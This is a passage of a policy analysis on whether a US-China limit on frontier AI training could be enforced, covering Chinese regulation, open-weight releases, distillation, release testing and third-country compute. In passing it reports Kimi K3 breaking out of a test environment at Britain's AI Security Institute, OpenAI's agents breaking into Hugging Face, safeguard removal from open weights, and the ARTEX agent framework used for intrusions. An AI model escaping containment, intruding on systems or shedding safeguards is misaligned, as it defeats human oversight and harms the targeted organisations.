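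Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent trained Hy4 to find and repair software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. The company still planned to publish the weights. On 16 November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights and promised smaller versions later, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

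Ding and Anderson, who reported on these changes for Bloomberg, link them to a series of government signals, including the October draft and the NDRC's announcement in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The timing is consistent with this link, but the companies also had their own reasons for making the changes.

Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of state command. The company had already kept its flagship closed in September 2025, 13 months before the draft, as The Decoder reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) attributes the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, since customers who can download its best model have less reason to pay for it. The draft also gave Alibaba little reason to withhold the weights, because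 a company that published them would get an automatic licence.

The cyber restrictions fit the draft better. The ministry offers automatic licences only for technologies on the restricted list, and a company that published a model capable of sophisticated attacks might be exporting a banned one. Removing those abilities would reduce the legal risk of publishing the model under the new rules. This would matter to Tencent even though its Hy4 model, which has 770 billion parameters according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, is well under the two-trillion threshold.

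But Tencent and Moonshot might have done the same without pressure from Beijing. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that wants foreign customers has good reason to avoid such publicity. American laboratories were also restricting their most capable cyber models. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

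The government's signals most likely encouraged steps that already appealed to the companies and required little sacrifice. Tencent and Moonshot gave up abilities that few paying customers need, while Alibaba kept something valuable to itself. These steps are very different from agreeing to stop training a better model while competitors watch.

### The sale that Beijing reversed

Beijing's treatment of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is much better evidence that the government can command companies. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The commerce ministry examined the deal, the NDRC led a security review, and in April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo it. According to ChinaTalk, they did. The buyer and the seller had both wanted the sale, so commercial choice cannot explain why they reversed it.

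The case also shows that a company cannot necessarily escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters. ChinaTalk interprets the October registration rule as making the Manus decision part of the export rules, because it applies when control of technology in China passes to a foreigner. Under the final catalogue, a similar sale could need an export licence. Founders may conclude that they should leave China before they develop anything there that Beijing can claim.

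Undoing a sale is easier than policing a limit on training. A sale has a named buyer and a date, and Meta publicly announced its purchase of Manus, whereas a laboratory can train a model without telling anybody. Manus was also not a frontier laboratory, and its agents relied on other companies' models. Most importantly, Beijing used its power to stop an American company from acquiring Chinese technology. It has yet to show publicly that it would stop a leading laboratory from building a better model.

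### A government that wants growth as well as control

Beijing's willingness to restrain its technology companies has risen and fallen in a cycle since 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). When the leadership thinks China is technologically weak, it relaxes its rules and relies on companies to catch up, and when it feels strong, it reasserts control.

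They divide the record into four eras. Until early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little. It then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, stopping Ant's share sale and punishing Didi. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, China was behind again, and the government loosened its restrictions. The fourth era began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence. The economy was still weak, however, so for the first time since 2017 the two conditions that shape policy, the leadership's confidence and the state of the economy, favored opposite policies.

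The October draft fits the theory quite well. Chinese laboratories had narrowed the American lead over the summer, and Beijing moved to control their best technology, but with enough exemptions to protect their sales. The theory gives less reason for confidence in a long agreement, because the first three eras each lasted two or three years. A five-year freeze like SALT I would probably outlast the political mood in which Beijing signed it. If Chinese laboratories fell further behind during the freeze, or if growth slowed sharply, the leadership would be tempted to relax enforcement.

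The exemptions also suggest that the laboratories have some influence. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. These companies are looking for customers abroad (Z.ai, for example, sells through Amazon's cloud service), and their next models will be larger. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, all far above the draft's threshold. The draft contains no strict licence requirement for online access, which would have cost such companies a great deal. In Putnam's terms, they seem to have had a part in ratifying the draft, though no company could have vetoed it.

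Local governments also complicate Beijing's control. Under existing rules, a company applies for a technology export licence to its provincial commerce department, which decides the case with the province's science officials. Both groups want the jobs and tax revenue that successful companies bring. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, and several local governments have invested in Z.ai. A provincial office could approve a doubtful export that the ministry in Beijing would have refused.

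Local leniency should be a smaller problem for a limit on frontier training. China has perhaps eight laboratories at or near the frontier, few enough for the central government to supervise directly. The problem would grow if the limit fell far enough to cover smaller companies and universities, because Beijing would have to rely on local officials to watch them.

### Would Beijing enforce a limit it had signed?

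Some opponents of a bargain accept that Beijing could control its laboratories but think it would choose not to. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Since China is behind in AI models and chips, they argue, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

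They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They also assert that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and give one example, the decline of the American telecoms equipment maker Lucent.

In 2015 Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The Soviet Union cheated on the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. An agreement with a dishonest partner can still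 have some value if the other side can detect violations.

The Chinese government forced Ant, Didi and Manus to accept heavy losses, so the party does not always protect its companies from rules. But the government acted in those cases because it wanted to, and no foreign government could have made it act. Dodge and Hochberg are right that this makes enforcement depend on the leadership's view of its own interests.

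Beijing has some interest in restraint. The commerce ministry defended the October draft by warning that "non-state actors" or malicious groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, and said it wanted AI to remain under human control. Even if the ministry may also have wanted to protect Chinese industry, a party so concerned with control has good reason to fear an AI system that its own citizens or companies could turn against it. That fear gives Beijing a reason to limit dangerous models in private hands, but it does not stop Beijing from building one for itself.

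Selective enforcement is therefore more plausible than general disobedience. Beijing could hold its commercial laboratories to the limit, publicise the penalties, and let one trusted laboratory continue in secret. An H100 chip in a large training run performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, those chips would supply about 1% of the AI computing power in China, so the secret run would hardly disrupt other work.

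Whether a secret run would be worth the risk to Beijing depends on the probability of discovery, *p*. Let *g* be what Beijing would gain from a run that nobody discovered, and *c* what it would lose if somebody did. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the gain were three times the loss, verification would have to detect more than 75% of violations to deter cheating. If the two were equal, it would have to detect more than 50%.

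Dodge and Hochberg's own account of China's position implies that China could lose a lot if it were caught cheating. If China is behind and benefits from American restraint, it would lose that benefit once Washington discovered the secret training run and released American laboratories from the limit. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that democracies often fail to act on what they discover, as the Allies failed to act when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles. That reply has some merit, but American laboratories would profit from resuming training, so they would do it much faster than the democracies of the 1930s rearmed.

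Dodge and Hochberg also give Washington too much credit when they contrast the two legal systems. Until Congress acts, a Chinese negotiator could equally doubt whether the United States would keep its side of the agreement. If they are right about China, the agreement would fail because one government had decided to cheat, which it could do just as easily with one laboratory as with eight.

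## Can an agreement reach open-weight models?

Both governments have much less power over a model once its developer has published the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide because every request went to computers it controlled. Moonshot permanently gave up the ability to do the same with Kimi K3 when it published the model's weights the following month.

### Nobody can recall a copy

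Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on Willison's software blog (2026), gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, a good office connection. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 20 chips, and running it comfortably takes a few more. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, two dozen cost $72 an hour. Few households would pay that, but a small company, a university department or a criminal gang could.

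The new owner can also retrain the model, which takes far less compute than building one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards out of open-weight models. Moonshot sees none of this, because the requests no longer pass through its servers. It could delete the files from Hugging Face if Beijing told it to, but Transpacifica points out that this would be a formality, since other copies would stay online. Even the companies that campaign for open weights accept, in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

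The people involved after a release differ a great deal in how easily a government can find them.

| Actor | Example | Can a government bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Moonshot, in Beijing | Yes, until it releases the weights |
| Host, which runs the model for customers | The seven services that offered K3 on the first day | Yes, if it is a sizeable business in that government's territory |
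| Adapter, which retrains the model | Cursor, an American company that used Kimi to help build its coding agent | Sometimes, if it is a known business |
| User with a private copy | Anybody with about two dozen suitable chips | Rarely, and only after finding the copy |

Too many people and companies adapt open-weight models for any government to negotiate with even a small fraction of them. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face start from Qwen. The number of downloaders is smaller than the number of downloads, since one company may download the same model repeatedly.

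Export rules mostly exempt published weights. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 restricted the export of weights from models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Publishing a single large model anywhere could therefore have freed a whole class of closed American models from control. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. China's proposed export rules would likewise stop applying to weights once they are public. Forbidding companies to export something that foreigners can already download makes little sense, but these exemptions let the least cautious publisher determine which models governments can control.

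### Learning from a rival's answers

Followers can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Those answers reflect the results of experiments that the leader paid for, so the follower can skip much of the trial and error.

Distillation helps more with post-training than with pretraining. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes a lot of compute. Post-training improves its performance on particular tasks, such as writing code. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while limits on rented computing power affect large pretraining runs. A follower short of chips therefore still has to pretrain its own model, but distillation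 can make that model better than its hardware would otherwise allow. Companies can also evade limits on access by opening accounts under false names.

Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing that. In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it alleged that people affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gives the alleged dates as 22 April to 5 June. That would be an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so such a campaign could be hard to spot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion, less than 0.2% of the 35 trillion that a developer might use for pretraining.

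These are allegations by a competitor that was asking Congress for help. In September Anthropic raised the total to nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Some Americans also doubt that distillation matters so much. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think it could explain K3 away, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks its importance is declining. The best evidence on the other side is a Reuters report from November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In it, a person familiar with Z.ai said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship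 model. This is only one anonymous source, but it fits Chan's account. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag by some months without being the main reason Chinese models are good.

Publishing a model's weights removes even this obstacle. Anyone with the weights can question the model without limit and without an account. They can also see the probability it gives to every possible next word, and a student model learns more from these probabilities than from the finished text. American developers also use Chinese models for training. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

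A bargain could commit both governments to punish distillation through false accounts, but in the autumn they were moving away from cooperation. On 19 October Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and a week later proposed its own penalties for foreigners who steal Chinese secrets.

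### The fight over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. The company claimed that K3 could compete with Fable 5, then the most advanced model available to the general public. Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that quality until early 2027. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Officials in Washington began to reconsider ideas they had rejected the year before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to trade with them. The White House had considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked both plans, but some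 of them had since left. In the week after K3's launch, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and claimed that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, their main argument was that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models but did not explain how it would treat open ones. Ball went much further, writing on X that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

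David Sacks, who was advising the White House from outside, thought the warnings were self-serving. He wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep rivals out of their market. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading laboratories or their allies proposed a new way to ban open models every three to five months.

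The open letter followed on 24 July, with 25 signatories including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", treat distillation as a normal technique, and address unlawful copying through narrower laws. The signatories also had commercial interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also sells chips to the many businesses that run open models.

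Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, so OpenAI was both warning about open models and defending them. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic had not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights.

In the statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who would ignore the rule, or the Chinese army, which might use a secret model. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the tests would have to be global to work, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an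 interest in preventing an AI-assisted attack.

Amodei's last point matters most for a bargain. If the danger comes from downloadable weights, an American law would not be enough, because it would cover only American publishers and nearly all the leading open models come from China. But his first two measures would make it harder to get Chinese cooperation on the third. They would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, although Anthropic's gain would not make the warning false.

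Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, debated options with Bessent and Lutnick, including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they turned instead to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times account in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the government completed its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which explicitly does not restrict open models that are already out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Washington could probably have pressured the large American hosts, but it decided not to for now.

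### Attackers and defenders

The clearest evidence of misuse came three months later. CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda began using a program named ARTEX on 17 October. ARTEX connects an AI model to hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the program ran mostly on DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the organisations.

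The attacks were cheap. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 model. Even at that rate, the input would have cost only about $1,200, and input tokens normally cost less than output tokens.

It is less clear that the group needed open weights. The published accounts do not establish whether it ran its own copy of DeepSeek or paid for the company's online service. DeepSeek could have cut off a paying customer but not a private copy. ARTEX also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and its documentation suggests it works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports. In a separate campaign described by the security firm Deepwatch, attackers combined a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude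 Code. People misuse closed models too, but the developers of those models can at least watch for misuse.

ARTEX is an example of a withdrawal that failed. Its author took the code down in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a paid edition.

The best case for open models also involves a cyberattack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the analysis because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, Uren writes. This supports the letter's claim about defenders, though closed developers could meet some of this need by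 giving trusted security teams a less restricted model.

Defenders may not gain as much in other fields. Amodei worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. A policy that is right for hacking could therefore be wrong for biology, so a test would have to examine the two separately.

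### An agreement signed two months late

Open models now lag closed ones by about four months on average. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, and open models gain it four months later, the outcome depends on when the two governments sign an agreement.

| Months after the closed model appears | If they sign in month 6 | If they sign in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
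| 0 | A closed model has the ability | A closed model has the ability |
| 2 | Talks continue | Both governments require a test before any release |
| 4 | A follower publishes a model with the same ability | The follower's model fails the test, and its government blocks release |
| 6 | The agreement begins, with the ability already public | The ability is still not public |

The later agreement would still be useful against the next dangerous ability, but not against this one. More generally, if the lag is *L* months and an agreement takes *d* months to take effect after signing, the governments have to sign within *L* − *d* months. If preparation takes one month, a lag of four months gives them three months to sign, and a lag of seven, the upper end of the British estimate for cyber skills, gives them six. The SALT negotiations took 30 months, so the governments would almost certainly have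 to agree on the test before any model could fail it.

The two governments could gain some time by learning about new abilities before release. Researchers usually measure the lag from one public release to another, but the leading developer knows about a new ability while the model is still private. If the developer told its government three months before release, and the two governments shared such warnings, a four-month lag would give them seven months. However, a follower might publish sooner than the average lag suggests.

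K3 shows how little time governments can have to act before a model's weights are released. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights came out. According to TechInformed, K3 took over none of the 41 targets in a test of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models took over 20 on average. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the testers also found its safeguards did not block offensive work. Moonshot, the Beijing company that developed K3, released the weights on schedule. If the results had been much worse, the two institutes would have had no authority to delay the release and only four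 days to persuade Moonshot to do so.

### Tests, delays and conditions on hosts

A test before release is the most useful thing the two governments could agree on, because the agreement still binds the publisher at that point. The testers would have to do what an attacker would do, which means removing the model's safeguards, giving it some extra training and connecting it to a program like ARTEX. They would also need a margin for error, because people who adapt published models keep finding ways to get more out of them. A model that barely passes may become dangerous within months, even if its publisher does nothing more.

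If a model fails, the developer's government can order it to withhold the weights or delay their release. A six-month delay would extend a four-month lag behind the leading closed models to ten months, giving software companies more time to repair flaws found with those models. Meanwhile, the developer could sell online access, which it can monitor and cut off.

Delaying the release of weights would probably hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it ran out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. Beijing might therefore ask for better access to chips in return for holding models back, the concession Amodei most wants Washington to refuse.

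Once a model's weights are released, large hosts are the main group that governments can still reach. Most customers will not buy two dozen chips to run K3, so they depend on a host. The host can check who they are, look for signs of an attack and cut them off. Moonshot's licence already requires hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are, although the requirement only works on companies that expect to be sued if they ignore it.

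The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres could be a legal template for regulating companies that host open-weight models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. But the rule applies only when a data centre provides a Chinese-owned company with computing power equal to at least about 760 H100s. That threshold is suited to catching training runs, but running K3 takes only about a thirtieth as much computing power, so a rule on hosting would have to depend on which model the host offers, regardless of the number of chips. It would still miss a spy agency or a gang that runs the model on its own machines.

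## Could firms in allied and third countries undo a bargain?

On 29 October 2026 Mistral AI, a company in Paris, published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4. A release test that bound only American and Chinese publishers would not have applied to Mistral.

A third-country firm is a developer or supplier based outside the United States and China. Mistral is the leading developer among them. Others supply equipment and parts that every developer needs, such as ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea. Some run large data centres and rent them out, including in the Gulf states. A developer could build a model that the bargain forbids, and a supplier or data centre operator could help somebody else build one.

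### How good is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral previewed the model on 6 October and gave developers, security specialists and government authorities about three weeks with it before publishing the weights. Moonshot had allowed 11 days for Kimi K3.

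During those weeks, extra training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28% to 41%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 40% and Kimi K3 scored 21%. On CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair real software flaws, Large 4 scored 79%, level with the best open model in the comparison. GLM-5.3 scored only 29% on that test, but its lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 74%, so the test must measure something besides general ability.

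news.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out that all these scores come from Mistral itself. On a broader index, Mistral claims first place only among Western open-weight models and concedes that Chinese ones are ahead. A fair guess is that Mistral trails the American leaders by six months to a year.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, two and a half times as many as an H100, the total would be 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × (5.2 × 10⁶), or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as the largest known Chinese training runs. This estimate is probably a little high, because it implies that Mistral trained on some 65 trillion tokens. With 35 trillion, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵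 FLOP.

Money is a tighter constraint. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. OpenAI expects to spend more than that on compute in an average month of 2026.

### Suppliers and data centres

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few firms that whoever controls it can restrict everyone downstream. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control because the goods could help build a bomb. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

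ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. SK Hynix is the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. China lacks a good substitute for any of these. Heffernan's opinion piece *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from China's best production process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

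These companies would not break a training limit themselves, but a bargain might need their help. If the two governments wanted to know where new AI chips were going, TSMC would have the best records. If Washington offered Beijing better chip-making equipment in return for restraint, the Dutch government would have to license ASML's exports. Involving Taiwan would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims the island and would be very unlikely to sign a document that treated the Taiwanese government as a partner.

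Large data centres are spreading to more countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. Europe's AI data centres will probably use about 2 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026. Companies announce more than they build, but even half of the Emirati project would exceed Europe's total.

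### Moving abroad and catching up

Companies could evade a bargain by moving training abroad. A laboratory could train a forbidden model through a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without relocating its staff. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people can use AI chips remotely, whereas a missile has to be where its owner needs it. A limit that applied only to training on American and Chinese soil would therefore be easy to avoid. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover any training run that an American or Chinese company controlled, wherever the chips were.

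Staff are harder to restrict than companies. In 1946 Congress barred Americans from helping to produce material for nuclear bombs abroad, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department barred them from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Washington could write a similar rule for AI training. But many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners, who could take their knowledge home. Beijing has shown that it will pursue a company that leaves, as it did with Manus, a start-up that moved to Singapore, but individual engineers would be harder to pursue.

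Chips can also reach China through third countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is large enough to suggest that a third country's officials can miss or ignore a great deal of this trade, though it does not prove smuggling, because customs offices classify goods differently.

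Firms in other countries could also weaken a bargain without any evasion, by improving their models while American and Chinese laboratories held back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause would last longer, but that the next developer would probably catch up "in a couple of years".

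A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the leaders stop after training models with 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times as much as Mistral used. If Mistral's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world chip sales, and better methods cut the compute it needs threefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 7.5 a year. Mistral would then catch up in *t* years, where 7.5ᵗ = 50, so *t* is about 1.9. If better methods cut the compute it needs sixfold a year instead, *t* falls to 1.4.

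Both figures are based on the assumption that progress would continue without the leaders. That is doubtful, because followers would have no newer models to distil. But a limit on training would leave American companies with spare chips and underused researchers, and outsiders would gladly rent the chips and hire the researchers.

### What the other 10% could train

Countries other than the United States and China account for about 10% of the computing performance of the clusters counted in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That share would be 2 million H100-equivalents based on Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million worldwide, or 1.7 million based on Stanford HAI's lower total of 17.1 million.

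Two million H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would together perform 8 × 10²⁰ a second. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half, and 7 × 10²⁷ in 100 days. The table gives the same calculation for smaller groups of chips. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, which implies roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The conversion from gigawatts is crude, and newer chips do more with the same power.

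| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's cluster for Large 4 | 10,000 | 290 days |
| A data centre of 1 gigawatt | 670,000 | 4 days |
| All of Europe at the end of 2026 | 1.3 million | 2 days |
| Everyone outside the United States and China, at 10% | 2 million | 1.4 days |
| The same group at Epoch AI's newer figure of about 18% | 3.6 million | 19 hours |

Nobody could use the last three groups for a single training run. The chips belong to many owners, including American cloud companies, and most are busy serving customers. Training also requires very fast connections between chips, which separate data centres usually lack.

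Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of the roughly 2 million outside the two countries. They would draw around 43 megawatts, so a single medium-sized data centre could house them. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 290,000, or about 15% of that total. One owner with a suitable site could therefore break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but probably no single owner outside the two countries could yet match a leader that is free to use ten times as much.

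The share of new AI computing power going to countries outside the United States has been falling. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reproduces Epoch AI figures in which the United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. That left 28% for all other countries in 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026. But with total sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the amount those countries receive would still nearly double.

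Europe 2031 projects that the world will have 370 gigawatts by 2031, with about 5% in Europe and 11% in other countries outside the United States and China. Those shares total about 60 gigawatts, twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral alone plans to have 1 gigawatt by 2030. A run that would take Mistral's present cluster most of a year could then be completed in four days.

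### Levers over outsiders

Washington's most far-reaching tool is the foreign direct product rule. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 Commerce applied it to chips that TSMC was making for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The rule reaches almost every advanced chip factory because they use some American equipment. ASML's EUV machines also contain American parts.

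The rule controls goods, so it would not stop Mistral from training on chips it already owns. But Mistral needs new chips from Nvidia to grow. Refusing chips would delay a determined outsider but not stop it. If Mistral received none after a bargain began, only better methods would close the gap in the example above, and catching up would take 3.6 years instead of 1.9.

A refusal might also drive customers away. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of the Biden administration's plan to ration chips by country, warned that the plan could push countries such as Malaysia, India and the Emirates towards rival AI technologies led by China. In the near term, China has little to offer them. Huawei's output of AI computing power is already tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks it could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Under a bargain,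 Beijing would also have promised not to supply the holdouts.

Washington could order American cloud companies to refuse customers who were training above the limit, although the law on remote access is unsettled. A few of these companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the order would affect most developers abroad, but it would not affect Mistral's own data centres.

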